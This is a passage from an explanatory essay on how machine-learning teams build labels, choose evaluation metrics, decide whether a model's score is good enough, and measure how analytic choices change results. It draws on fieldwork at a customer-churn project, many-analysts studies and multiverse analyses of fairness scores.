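All these methods end with one answer per item. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers from 2020 to 2025, argues that this treats disagreement as noise when it often carries information. It cites a study of Twitter posts by people from vulnerable groups in Chicago, in which community members marked more posts as aggressive than student annotators did. If the students had outnumbered the community members, a majority vote would have discarded the judgement of the people who knew the setting best.

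Agreement between annotators can also mislead. According to Munir and colleagues, annotators on crowdsourcing platforms often report that they can lose their pay if they depart from the instructions, so they have a reason to give the answer they think the client wants. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), which draws on several weeks of fieldwork at two annotation companies and 24 interviews, also examines the conditions and standards under which annotators interpret data, not just their own views.

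But some disagreement is noise, such as when a worker clicks at random. To identify it, a team could give annotators some of the same items again a few weeks later. Those with a considered view will mostly repeat their answers, unlike those who were guessing.

Teams increasingly have a model suggest labels for people to check. Munir and colleagues warn that a suggested label tends to anchor the checker's judgement. If a team makes both its training and its test labels this way, the labelling model's mistakes can enter both sets and, like the annotators' mistake about newsletters, not show up in the score.

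### Constructed answers can still be wrong

*Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026), written for a machine-learning conference, argues that people construct all ground truths, including those that come from instruments. One example is a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars. Its makers counted a crater as fresh if it appeared in a later image but not in an earlier one. A new crater without a suitable earlier image would therefore count as not fresh, whatever it looked like.

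In another Martian example, a model that sorted the surface into 14 types of terrain was right 74% of the time. The researchers merged the types into five, trained a new model and got 92%. Some improvement was to be expected, because confusing two merged types no longer counts as an error. Högberg and colleagues point out that the right set of labels depends on what the labels are for. People choosing a landing site for a rover, for example, would have to decide whether they needed all 14 types.

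Labels taken from experts involve choices too. A widely used dataset classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous on the basis of a field guide, and its makers grouped species of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones. This is prudent for anyone who might eat the mushrooms, but the dataset doesn't show which species were of unknown edibility, so its users can't check how a model performs on the rest. Högberg and colleagues propose the term *situated reliability* for the idea that a ground truth is reliable only in a particular context.

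One objection to treating ground truths as merely a set of alternatives is that people can check some labels independently. A lender eventually finds out whether a borrower repaid, and a biopsy can show that a radiologist misread a scan. If a label can turn out to be wrong, some ground truths are better than others.

Högberg and colleagues argue that different equipment, people or categories would have produced a different ground truth. This is their answer to a related objection, that datasets are simply the best available representations of natural facts. They also argue that experts are not neutral instruments, because doctors disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier readings. They accept that more data may improve a model, but not that it can remove the element of choice.

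This answer establishes that somebody always chooses, but not that the choices are equally good, and the paper doesn't claim that they are. In its crater example, Högberg and colleagues say that some "genuinely fresh" craters probably received the wrong label, which makes sense only if a crater's age doesn't depend on how people classify it. The amount of choice also varies. Once a lender has fixed a date and an amount, there is little left to decide about whether a borrower has repaid, whereas the most striking thing in a photograph depends almost entirely on whom the researchers ask and how they combine the answers.

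Jaton (2021), in *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*, wants critics to stop treating bias as bad in itself. Jaton describes biases as the outside points of reference an algorithm needs in order to learn anything, with ground-truth datasets as the clearest example. Jaton concludes that "a bias-free ML algorithm is an oxymoron", drawing on the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who showed in 1980 that a learning program without any bias could do little more than look up the examples it had stored. A program given only 2 and 4 as members of a category cannot determine whether 6 belongs unless it is biased towards a rule such as "even numbers" over one such as "numbers below five".

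Jaton says that people must fight harmful biases, such as those of search engines that marginalise women, but worries that computer scientists will not take a general campaign against bias seriously because they know that learning requires it. Jaton would rather ask where a team hesitated between real alternatives when it defined the problem, collected the data and chose the labels.

The argument confuses two things called bias. Mitchell's bias is a preference between rules that fit the examples equally well, while labels are part of the examples. A program needs both, but its need for a preference doesn't justify labelling newsletters as spam. Jaton's practical advice doesn't depend on the comparison, though. A team that admits it had to choose will find it easier to say what else it considered.

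The advice also applies to algorithms that learn without labels, such as clustering algorithms. Jaton found that the developers of several prizewinning algorithms of this kind still relied on human-labelled datasets to show that their results were good. Jaton's short essay *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions* extends the point to generative AI, because an image generator combines algorithms that learn from labels with others that need labels only for evaluation.

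Högberg and colleagues recommend that researchers build several ground truths for the same problem and compare a model's results on each. The company with the ten messages could do this with the labels its three clerks have already supplied. It would be much harder for one of the medical projects Högberg and colleagues describe, in which experienced neurologists spent hours painting regions onto images of the brain.

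## Deciding whether a result is good enough to use

A team with labelled test cases can score a model, but somebody still has to decide whether the score is high enough to act on. Passi and Jackson followed one such decision at DeltaTribe, a DeepNetwork subsidiary that provides online customer-management services to thousands of clients, including dentists, vets and car businesses. DeltaTribe wanted to know which customers were likely to cancel, so that its staff could contact them before they did.

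### A score of 30%

When the fieldwork began in June 2017, two data scientists had each settled on a model. David's used subscription records, such as which services a customer had switched on. The company collected these monthly and had kept two years of them. Max's used records of what customers did on the platform and when. The company collected these daily but overwrote the previous day's file, so Max had much less history. Both believed that more data was better, yet David's model scored about 20% and Max's about 30%. Martin, the director of data science, was disappointed in both models.

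About three in ten of the customers Max's model flagged as likely to cancel did so. The team called such figures accuracy, but a footnote defines them as precision, as it does for the loan model. Parth, a business analyst at DeltaTribe, had expected a "silver bullet" with a score of 80% or 90%. In October, he said his expectations "were shattered" by the real figure.

The scores did not improve, but the data scientists became less concerned about them. David pointed out that customers cancel to save money or because their boss tells them to, which nobody can know from the data. Daniel, the team's project manager, argued that the company learned something even from poor results. Passi and Jackson summarise the reasoning as treating a score of 30 as 30 more than zero instead of 70 less than 100.

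As with the loan model, the score should be compared with what random picks would achieve, not with zero. That depends on the cancellation rate, which Passi and Jackson do not give. If 2% of all customers cancel, Max's list is fifteen times as good as a random one. If 18% cancel, it is less than twice as good, and David's 20% is hardly better than chance.

The team also changed what it gave the analysts. At first it labelled each customer as likely or not likely to cancel, which drew attention to how many labels were wrong. Later it provided each customer's estimated probability of cancelling, sorted from highest to lowest. Martin suggested that the business staff contact the customers at the top of the list, and told his team that "by doing this we deemphasize the 30%".

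A ranked list of customers is more useful than a set of labels, even though the predictions are no better, because staff can start at the top and stop when they run out of time. If the ranking is any good, customers near the top will also cancel more often than flagged customers in general. The team could have checked this by counting the cancellations among the first 50 customers, the next 50 and so on.

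### Which mistakes matter

Daniel complained that when business staff heard "90% accuracy", they thought each customer on the list had a 90% chance of leaving. The footnote defines accuracy as precision, and a precision of 90% means that nine in ten customers on the list leave, so by that definition the staff were right. Daniel's complaint makes sense only if accuracy means the share of all customers whom the model classifies correctly, so the team may not have used the word consistently.

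Jasper, DeltaTribe's chief technology officer, imagined that the company contacts 2,700 customers a month, 500 of whom are likely to cancel. In this example, recall is the share of those 500 that a model flags, and *specificity* is the share of the other 2,200 that it leaves unflagged.

| Customers flagged | Would cancel | Precision | Recall | Specificity | All customers classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
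| 2,700 | 500 | 18.5% | 100% | 0% | 18.5% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 100% | 77% | 81.5% |
| 200 | 60 | 30% | 12% | 94% | 78.5% |
| None | 0 | undefined | 0% | 100% | 81.5% |

In Jasper's example, flagging all 2,700 corresponds to what the company already does, and flagging 1,000 is an improvement he said he would like. The list of 200 is invented to match the precision of Max's model.

A model that flags 1,000 customers, including all 500 who would leave, wrongly flags 500 who would stay. It doesn't flag the other 1,700, so it classifies 2,200 of the 2,700 correctly. A model that flags nobody also classifies 2,200 correctly. The last column therefore shows the same figure for the list Jasper wanted and for an empty one.

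Jasper wanted high recall first and better precision later. His staff already contacted every customer, so leaving some safe customers off the list would save work, but leaving off customers who were about to cancel would lose business. The data science team aimed for specificity instead, so that DeltaTribe would not waste effort on healthy customers. According to Passi and Jackson, the team thought this would serve both of Jasper's aims, but the table suggests that it could undermine recall. The easiest way to raise specificity is to flag fewer people, and the list of 200 has a specificity of 94% but misses 440 of the 500 customers who would cancel.

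However, the team could not have given Jasper his list of 1,000 just by changing a setting, because a ranked list normally becomes less precise further down. If 30% of the top 200 would cancel, the top 1,000 would probably include no more than about 300 of the 500.

How good a score needs to be depends on what the mistakes cost. Suppose a call costs $20 and persuades one in ten customers who were about to cancel to stay, and each customer who stays is worth $1,000. Calling a customer who was about to cancel then brings in $100 on average, so a list makes money if more than 20% of the people on it would have cancelled. Calling the 200 flagged customers costs $4,000 and brings in $6,000, whereas calling all 2,700 customers costs $54,000 and brings in $50,000. On these invented figures, Max's model would be worth using and David's would break even, although both fall far short of 80%. If a call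 cost only $5, calling everybody would earn $36,500 after costs and calling the 200 would earn $5,000, so DeltaTribe would do better without the model.

Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on large language models. One of them had chosen the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, because it gave colleagues a single number, even if they didn't know what it meant. In Jasper's example, the F1 score is 67 for the list of 1,000, 31 for calling everybody and 17 for the list of 200. It therefore ranks calling everybody above the list of 200, which is right at $5 a call but wrong at $20.

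### Approval by intuition

On 9 June 2017 the data science team presented its results to Parth and Charles, DeltaTribe's two analysts on the project. The results included a *feature importance list*, which ranks features by how much weight the model gives them. Within minutes both analysts called the results useful. Performance measures came up once in the hour-long meeting, and nobody inspected any customer accounts.

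The analysts relied on the list. Its important features included how much customers used the platform and whether they had enabled email and voice services. Martin asked whether this matched their gut feeling. "Definitely!" Charles replied. "These are things we already focus on."

Parth then asked why a feature that DeltaTribe considered important was not in the top ten. Daniel said this did not necessarily mean the models were wrong. If the company already focused on that feature, it would have retained at-risk customers, and the feature would have become less important over time. He also said that models use "a lot of complex math" to find things people may not know.

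The effect Daniel described can occur. If staff phone every customer who stops logging in and persuade most of them to stay, a lack of logins will no longer predict cancellation. But Charles approved the list because the company already focused on its top features, and by Daniel's argument those features should have lost importance too. The team might have been able to test Daniel's explanation by using David's two years of records to check whether the missing feature had mattered more before DeltaTribe began to focus on it.

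Together, these responses left little that could count against the model. People could take familiar features as confirmation, and surprising or missing ones as discoveries or signs of the company's own success. In another project, business staff did reject a model because its results completely matched their existing beliefs and gave them "no new information". A list could therefore fail if it contained no surprises, and presumably also if it contained only surprises. Any mixture of familiar and surprising features could pass, whether the model was right about 30% of the customers it flagged or 3%.

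Jasper, by contrast, was willing to accept a surprising result if he understood the main factors and the process that had produced it. This is a better check, because somebody can find a mistake in the process whether or not they like the result.

Intuition can also be a good check if people say in advance what they expect. Parth and Charles could have written down their own top ten and what would make them suspect an error. One reason for suspicion is a feature that predicts cancellation too well, such as a request for a final invoice, which customers make only after deciding to leave. A model that relied on such requests would do well in tests but give its warnings too late. Someone who knows the business would probably notice this faster than someone who looked only at the score.

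Twelve of the people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed began with informal "vibe checks", trying a system out and seeing what they thought of its answers. One had started listing what they liked and disliked in the answers and using the list as criteria for later tests. Another, who was building a writing assistant, scored answers out of ten in a huge spreadsheet but said the method was still basically vibes. Such scores are subjective, but they let the person compare two versions of a product and notice when their own standards change.

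### A higher score and a worse reception

Parth and Charles agreed to a pilot test at the end of the June meeting, although most of the customers the models flagged did not cancel. AutoServe's business staff would not agree to a pilot test of the loan model, which had a precision of 76%.

Bart, the project manager at AutoServe, said they got a PowerPoint presentation with a short note about the numbers and the technique. He felt that Max was only asking them "do you like these numbers?" rather than asking them to evaluate the model. They did not like the numbers. Max tried to explain how the model worked, but the formulas soon became overwhelming.

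Passi and Jackson distinguish explanations of how a method works in general from explanations of why the model gave a particular person a particular score. For the neural network Max used, a general explanation might describe how training adjusts a large set of numerical weights until the predictions fit the examples. Data scientists offered general explanations, while most business staff wanted to know the reasons for particular decisions.

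Max said the size of the data and the complexity of the network made it hard to give reasons for the model's outputs. He also thought the reasons were "not that important", and compared the model to a child who learns to say "hi" back without anybody asking why. Martin could describe the algorithm, its strengths and weaknesses, and how the team had tested it, but not why one customer scored 0.9 and another 0.84. He hoped for "implicit trust with explicit verification", meaning that the business staff would accept the outputs as correct for the time being and a pilot would show whether they were useful. If they weren't, he was "perfectly okay to call it a failure".

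Martin's offer of a pilot to make up for the missing explanations was reasonable, but without explanations the staff did not trust the model enough to run one.

The feature importance list may explain why DeltaTribe's analysts were more willing, but the stakes differed too. A wrong prediction at DeltaTribe wasted a phone call. AutoServe would have tried the model on dealers who paid for its leads and could stop buying them. Two projects with different staff cannot show which difference mattered more.

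People also want explanations for different purposes. Charles said the probabilities helped DeltaTribe decide which customers to contact, but not why. Someone about to phone a customer needs to know what to talk about, even if every score is correct. At AutoServe, the staff wanted to know whether the reasons behind the model's output were good before they relied on it.

Software can now generate possible reasons for a single prediction, but a plausible reason may not help anyone make a better decision. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites research by Amarasinghe and colleagues in which explanation methods that seemed helpful in simplified tests failed under realistic conditions.

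### Negotiated standards

Passi and Jackson conclude that people in these projects established trust by negotiating with each other as well as calculating. In *Making data science systems work*, Passi and Sengers (2020) also draw on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. They report that people negotiated even how to assess whether a system worked.

Trust depended partly on who had done the work. DeepNetwork's data scientists trusted datasets from business analysts more than those from data engineers, and business teams trusted results from senior staff. Passi and Jackson also saw several cases in which people broke a disappointing score down into different kinds of mistake, but people often took high scores at face value. High scores need the same scrutiny. For example, the loan model's 76% looked respectable partly because Max had deleted the hardest cases.

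More recent fieldwork describes a project that had no agreed standard. Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, studied a program that sorts proposals by theme on the Brazilian government's platform for public participation. The platform has received more than 60,000 proposals. They analysed 43 project documents and other records from January 2025 to March 2026, and interviewed six people. One interviewee had expected "a high hit rate" but said the team had never defined what counted as high. Another said that people who were shown the F1 score still did not know what the result meant.

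Domain experts looked at examples and judged whether each proposal belonged under its theme. Others considered whether the program was "mature enough" to release without harming the platform's credibility. Hardly any of this appeared in the project's records, where the researchers found 61 criteria for judging the program and only one recorded a domain expert's judgement. Ferreira, one of the researchers, worked on the team as an engineer. This gave the researchers access, but it also meant that one of them had taken part in decisions they were studying.

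Wisnuwardani's doctoral thesis, *The Influence of the Open-Endedness of Data* (2022), describes how data scientists in Indonesia negotiate standards with business teams. It draws on 49 interviews, 23 of them with 17 data scientists. One data scientist wanted to improve a model's accuracy but had to agree on a minimum with a business team that needed results quickly. Another said that business teams would accept a model 3–5% below its target if it was cheaper.

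The thesis's main argument is that data scientists claim to be objective but rely on intuition. Interviewees said they help decision-makers by telling them what the data show, but they also said they use hunches to choose variables and their own judgement to weight them. One said that making decisions should not be part of the job, then admitted to influencing them: "I indirectly poise the decisions to a particular direction."

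Wisnuwardani argues that metrics help data scientists manage this tension, because a model that reaches its target looks objective whatever choices went into it. One data scientist built a program that scored job candidates and gave the most weight to their seniority, but later realised that this was unfair to skilled people who had lacked opportunities for promotion. The team tested a revised version on candidates recruiters had hired, and adopted it because it was more accurate. But this test measures agreement with recruiters' past choices, so it would reward any bias towards seniority that the recruiters shared.

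There may be less of a contradiction here than the thesis suggests, since scientists often use hunches to decide what to test, and the test can still be objective. It becomes a problem when people also use judgement to decide what counts as good enough, then present the result as if it came from the data alone.

Using judgement to set the standard a result must meet can be sensible if people are open about it. A data scientist at a transport company wanted to suggest chat replies that addressed drivers and customers as "Sir" or "Madam", based on their names. Perhaps 95% of the drivers were men, so a program that called every driver "Sir" would have been right about 95% of the time. After discussions with the product and legal teams, the data scientists used a gendered greeting only when the prediction was at least 99% certain, and a neutral one otherwise. This standard reflected the consequences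 of a mistake, since the wrong greeting could offend somebody and a neutral one would do almost no harm.

The pandemic prevented Wisnuwardani from observing a team at work as planned, so the evidence is mostly what people said in interviews and at online events. Wisnuwardani says that the tension between objectivity and intuition is an inference from the interviewees' accounts, not something they described themselves. A researcher did watch DeepNetwork's data scientists at work, and they openly discussed how to interpret their numbers, at least when the numbers were low.

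### What a pilot can settle

Agreement among staff is not evidence that a model works, because Parth, Charles, Daniel and Martin could all have approved of the feature list and been wrong about the customers. A pilot is a better test because customers cancel or stay regardless of what the staff have agreed. Passi and Jackson do not report the result of DeltaTribe's pilot.

Pilots can also mislead. Suppose staff call the 200 customers at the top of the list and 54 of them cancel. The calls may have kept 6 customers who would otherwise have left, or they may have made no difference. To find out, DeltaTribe would have to call a random half of the 200 and compare how many cancelled in each half.

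Even then, 200 customers are too few to show whether the calls work. If the calls persuade one in ten of those about to cancel to stay, the company can expect about 30 cancellations among the 100 customers it doesn't call and 27 among the 100 it does. A difference of three could easily be due to chance. To have a good chance of detecting an effect of this size, DeltaTribe would need about 3,500 flagged customers in each group, more than the 2,700 in Jasper's whole example. So a small pilot could seem to fail even if the calls were worth making.

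The company needs fewer customers to test whether the model can identify people who are about to leave. It could leave the flagged customers alone and count how many cancel, but it would lose some it might have kept.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* argues that people should judge a model by its effects, compared with what the organisation does already. To make that comparison in the pilot, DeltaTribe could have asked Parth and Charles to pick 200 customers themselves. If 28% of their picks had cancelled, a model whose picks cancelled 30% of the time would have added little. Martin proposed a pilot of the loan model to find out whether lenders thought the leads had improved. Counting the loans and sales that followed would have been a stricter test.

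Deploying a model does not by itself show that it helps. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) warns that valuing deployment alone encourages people to "toss ML models over the fence", and recommends borrowing methods for field experiments from economics and medicine.

The Brazilian team did not run such an experiment. Ferreira and colleagues found no evidence that anybody had tested whether the themes were useful to the officials or citizens they were meant for. In a related project, the team had expected to compare a model's predictions with human moderators' decisions, but "never got feedback from them". One interviewee said the electoral calendar had prevented the release of a system the team considered ready, although nobody had measured whether it was ready.

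## Measuring how much the choices change results

Fieldwork cannot show how much a different choice would have changed a result, because each project that Passi and Jackson describe happened only once. Nobody is known to have trained a second loan model on data that kept the leads between 476 and 525, so we can only guess at the effect of deleting them.

Fieldwork at a few sites also cannot show how common these choices are. Passi and Jackson explain that DeepNetwork applies data science to its business and is not driven by research in the way that Google or Amazon is, and teams at research-driven companies may work differently. DeepNetwork's human resources and legal departments also vetted the research documents. Companies that would have refused access may have more to hide or only more cautious lawyers, so it is hard to tell which way this selection biases the evidence. An ethnographer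 who is also a colleague may stop noticing habits that everybody on the team shares.

Vivid cases are also more likely to be published. Passi and Jackson picked their two projects for the tensions in them and call the projects broadly representative, but readers can't check this. A project in which the first target worked and everybody accepted the score would have made a less interesting paper, and there may be many such projects.

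To measure the effect of a choice, researchers have to repeat the analysis with a different choice. They have done this by giving the same data to many teams, and by having a computer repeat the analysis with each alternative on a list.

### Many teams with the same data

In a *many-analysts* study, the organisers give independent teams the same data and the same question, then compare the answers. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the referees they had played under during their careers.

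The organisers compared the answers as *odds ratios*. Here, an odds ratio is the odds of a red card for players with very dark skin divided by the odds for players with very light skin, so 1 means no difference. If very light-skinned players get a red card once every 80 games, an odds ratio of 1.31 means very dark-skinned players get one about once every 61 games.

The teams' estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference, one that would rarely arise by chance if skin tone didn't matter. The other nine did not, and no team found a significant difference in the opposite direction.

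The range makes the disagreement look larger than it was, because 24 of the 29 estimates lie between 1.0 and 1.5. The highest estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the values compatible with the data) from 0.11 to 78.66. A reader who picked one of the 29 analyses at random would probably have learned that the odds were modestly higher for dark-skinned players, but would have had about a three in ten chance of reading that the difference was not significant.

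The teams used 21 different combinations of *covariates*, the other facts about players and referees that an analysis takes into account. Ten teams adjusted for a player's club or league. The data recorded only the player's club and league at the time of collection, but a red card might date from years earlier, when the player was at another club. One team leader noticed that this adjustment might explain some of the non-significant results. The organisers asked the ten teams to rerun their models without it and let them decide which version to submit.

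The results vary partly because the question can mean two things. It can be about the plain difference in red cards between dark-skinned and light-skinned players, which needs no covariates. It can also be about the difference between players who are alike in everything else that might earn them a red card, which is closer to a question about discrimination. If dark-skinned players more often play in positions where fouls are common, the first difference will be larger than the second, and both can be correct. Twenty teams adjusted for position, while three used no covariates except the number of games.

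Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) ran a similar study with brain scans, *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, 70 teams received scans of 108 people making decisions under risk. For each of nine hypotheses, a team had to say whether a particular brain region showed significant activity. No two teams prepared the images the same way, and *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports that these differences affected their conclusions.

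Yes-or-no answers can exaggerate disagreement. Two teams with almost the same result will give opposite answers if one result is just above the threshold for significance and the other is just below it. Similarly, two borrowers with scores of 499 and 501 would have fallen into different categories at AutoServe.

### How wide the spread really is

The largest dispute concerns *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), in which Breznau, Rinke and colleagues asked 73 teams to use an international survey to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies. The organisers tried to remove any reason to look for a striking result by promising coauthorship to everyone who finished, whatever they found, and asking the teams to submit their plans before running their models.

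Seventy-one teams produced numerical results from 1,253 models. A quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significant. Some teams drew a separate conclusion for each of the two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and in 12 said that it could not be tested with the data.

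Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the variation in the estimates. They recorded 107 features of the models and teams, such as how a team measured immigration and which countries it included, and looked for the combination that best predicted the results. Even so, 95.2% of the variation remained unexplained. The researchers' expertise and their earlier views on immigration explained very little.

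In *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes* (2023), Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele objected that the estimates barely differed in size. In 90% of them, a one-unit rise in immigration went with a rise or fall in support of less than 4% of a standard deviation. With tens of thousands of survey responses, even an effect that small can be statistically significant. In *Reply to Mathur et al* (2023), Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke conceded that they should have paid more attention to effect sizes. But they pointed out that the teams had also relied on significance, which was the best predictor of the teams' conclusions.

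Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, argued that the teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one. The survey asked about six policies, including pensions, health care and housing, and there is no reason why immigration should affect support for all of them equally. Engzell also noted that much of the variation was between models from the same team. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, put the variation between teams at 11.2% of the total, which they considered far from trivial. They said there was not yet enough evidence to know whether more precise questions would greatly reduce the spread.

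The criticisms seem right about the numbers. If 11.2% of the variation is between teams, nearly 89% is between models that the same team ran, often for different survey questions. The phrase "massive variation" is also hard to justify when nearly all the estimates are close to zero. However, the teams still reached conflicting conclusions. Depending on which team it covered, a newspaper could have reported that immigration undermines support for social policies or that it does not.

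Conclusions about the same 71 teams also depended on the choices of those who studied them. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reported that researchers' ideology influenced the teams' findings. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* traces this result to a coding error that left out four teams whose results contradicted it. When the error is corrected, the effect is no longer significant.

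### Whether better analysts would agree

If poor analyses caused most of the spread, competent analysts could largely ignore it. In *One data set, many analysts*, Kummerfeld and Jones (2023) identify three pitfalls that contributed to the variation in such studies and suggest how to avoid them. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* states its main finding, about one brain-imaging method, in its title. But in the football study, neither the analysts' expertise nor other analysts' ratings of their work explained the differences.

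Organisers may also choose questions on which analysts are especially likely to disagree. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) avoided this by taking a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 and selecting one claim from each. At least five analysts reanalysed the data behind each claim, producing 504 reanalyses.

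| Result of the reanalyses | Share |
|---|---|
| Same conclusion as the original | 74% |
| No effect, or inconclusive | 24% |
| Opposite effect | 2% |

The estimated effect sizes were less stable than the conclusions. Only 34% of the new estimates came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% came within 0.20. All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half agreed for 80.

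Analysts who rated themselves as more expert were no more likely to match the original results. Agreement was higher for experiments than for observational studies, which use data about things the researchers did not control. This matters for machine learning because records of customers, borrowers and patients are mostly observational.

These figures could be too high or too low. The analysts had access to the original papers, which may have drawn them towards the same methods, though some may have wanted to find something different. The researchers left out studies whose data they could not obtain or whose published results they could not reproduce. Still, this study is a better guide than the earlier ones to what usually happens when somebody else analyses the same data. The conclusion changes about a quarter of the time but is rarely reversed.

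### Running every combination

A single analyst can also test alternative choices using *multiverse analysis*, which Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced to psychology in 2016. The analyst runs the analysis under every reasonable combination of choices to see how much the results vary.

1. The analyst lists the decisions that the analysis involves.
2. For each decision, the analyst lists the options that somebody could reasonably defend.
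3. A computer forms every combination, with one option from each decision.
4. The computer runs the whole analysis once for each combination.
5. The analyst examines the spread of results and checks which decisions affect them most.

In the bakery example, sales on the five Saturdays were 80, 84, 78, 82 and 40 loaves. The owner can keep or drop the day the oven failed. For the day when 84 loaves sold out, the owner can keep the figure, drop the day, or raise the figure to 100 as a guess at the real demand. The owner can then base the number of loaves to bake on the mean of past sales, the median (the middle value), the mean plus 10%, or the highest figure. Together, these choices allow 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 analyses.

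| Oven day | Sold-out day | Mean | Median | Mean plus 10% | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep at 84 | 73 | 80 | 80 | 84 |
| Keep | Drop | 70 | 79 | 77 | 82 |
| Keep | Raise to 100 | 76 | 80 | 84 | 100 |
| Drop | Keep at 84 | 81 | 81 | 89 | 84 |
| Drop | Drop | 80 | 80 | 88 | 82 |
| Drop | Raise to 100 | 85 | 81 | 94 | 100 |

The answers in the table range from 70 to 100 loaves, but 15 of the 24 lie between 79 and 85. The effect of one decision can also depend on another. Dropping the oven day adds 8 to 10 loaves to the answer if the owner uses the mean, one loaf with the median, and none with the highest figure.

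The most common answer among the 24 results is not necessarily the best. If the owner added three more ways to allow for unmet demand, a larger share of the results would be high, even though nothing about the bakery had changed.

### Fairness scores from 0 to 1

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied the method to machine learning. They used US census data to predict whether people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 had public health insurance. They listed nine design decisions, such as whether to include race as a feature and whether to group ages into bands. Each decision had two to five options, and they trained and scored a model for each of the 61,440 combinations.

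Their fairness score is the largest gap between any two racial groups in either a model's recall or its specificity. A score of 0 means that the model performs equally well for every group on both measures. A score of 1 could mean that it identifies everyone with insurance in one group and no one with insurance in another. The models' fairness scores spanned the full range from 0 to 1, and many models with similar F1 scores had very different fairness scores.

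The choice of how to divide the data into training and test sets had the most influence, accounting for 37.5% of the variation. An analyst can divide the data purely at random, or keep the proportions of insured people, racial groups, or both the same in each set. Another 31% came from the interaction between this choice and the threshold for classifying somebody as insured. Fieldwork could easily miss a decision of this kind, because few ethnographers would find the splitting of a dataset noteworthy.

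Simson and colleagues then kept each model's predictions fixed and changed only how they evaluated them. They compared all racial groups separately or merged the minorities into one group, included or excluded the smallest groups, and used the full test set or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles. This gave 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 evaluations. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst fairness scores differed by at least 0.9. One model scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another. A company could therefore make an unfair model look fair by choosing the evaluation, which the researchers call "fairness hacking". They recommend publishing the scores from all the evaluations.

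Very small groups probably explain some of this range. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the training data. If a test set contains two insured people from such a group, the model's recall for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one or two people can determine the score for the whole model. Merging the minority groups avoids this problem but can hide unfair treatment of one of those groups.

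The range also includes an option that Simson and colleagues strongly discourage, which is leaving small groups out of an evaluation. They included it because it occurs in published research. Technical skill does not settle which options are acceptable, so somebody has to decide. In a 2025 study, Simson and other researchers used input from the public to rule options in or out.

Training 61,440 models takes a lot of computation, but a random 1% of them, about 614, was enough to identify the most important decisions. Evaluating one finished model in 28 ways takes much less computation, so an organisation that buys a model could reasonably ask for this evaluation.

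### The same accuracy, different people

Many models can have the same accuracy but make different predictions about individuals. Suppose two loan models each classify 90 of 100 applicants correctly. If they are wrong about the same ten people, they agree about everybody. If they share only four mistakes, each is wrong about six people whom the other classifies correctly, so they disagree about 12. If they share none, they disagree about 20.

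In general, two models that are each wrong about a given share of cases can disagree about up to twice that share. Their accuracy scores do not show how often they disagree. In the middle case, a lender that picks one of the two models also decides what happens to 12 applicants, and it has no reason based on the scores to prefer either outcome.

Models built with the same method can also disagree. Simson and colleagues cite research in which training on different random samples of the same dataset changed the predictions for individuals. These differences can affect some groups more than others, as Watson-Daniels and colleagues found when they changed which outcome a hospital model predicted.

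A lender could train several equally accurate models and have a person examine the applications on which the models disagree. This would catch decisions that depend on chance differences in training, but not mistakes that all the models share, such as those learned from faulty labels.

### Choices that nobody listed

A multiverse analysis varies only the choices that researchers have listed. Simson and colleagues, for example, left each type of model on its default settings because other researchers had already studied the effect of changing them. Breznau and colleagues write that researchers also make decisions so small that they "often do not even register as decisions". The machine-learning students who assumed straight-line distance made such a decision, and before the instructor spoke they would probably not have listed the similarity measure as a choice.

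Many-analysts studies reveal some unlisted choices because each team brings its own habits. But the teams all start with a question and a dataset somebody else prepared. In the football study, two people had rated the players' skin tone from photographs, which were available for only 1,586 of the 2,053 players. Players without photographs tended to be new or to have just moved up from a lower league. None of the 29 teams could find out what difference the missing ratings made. AI agents can now repeat an analysis more cheaply than human teams, but they also depend on the data and question they receive.

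Fieldwork is a better way to find these earlier choices, such as AutoServe's switch from matching borrowers with dealers to predicting credit scores. That switch may have affected someone with a credit score of 490 more than any setting in Max's model did.

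## Working with pre-trained models and AI agents

The students who split Gothic novels at the quotation marks wrote their own script, and Max prepared AutoServe's leads himself. Analysts now do much less of this work by hand. Neural networks learn their own features from raw images or text. Many teams start from a *pre-trained model*, a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset. Others give the whole analysis to an *AI agent*, a program in which a language model writes code, runs it and uses the output to choose the next step. Fieldwork from 2014 to 2017 may therefore describe choices that hardly anyone still makes.

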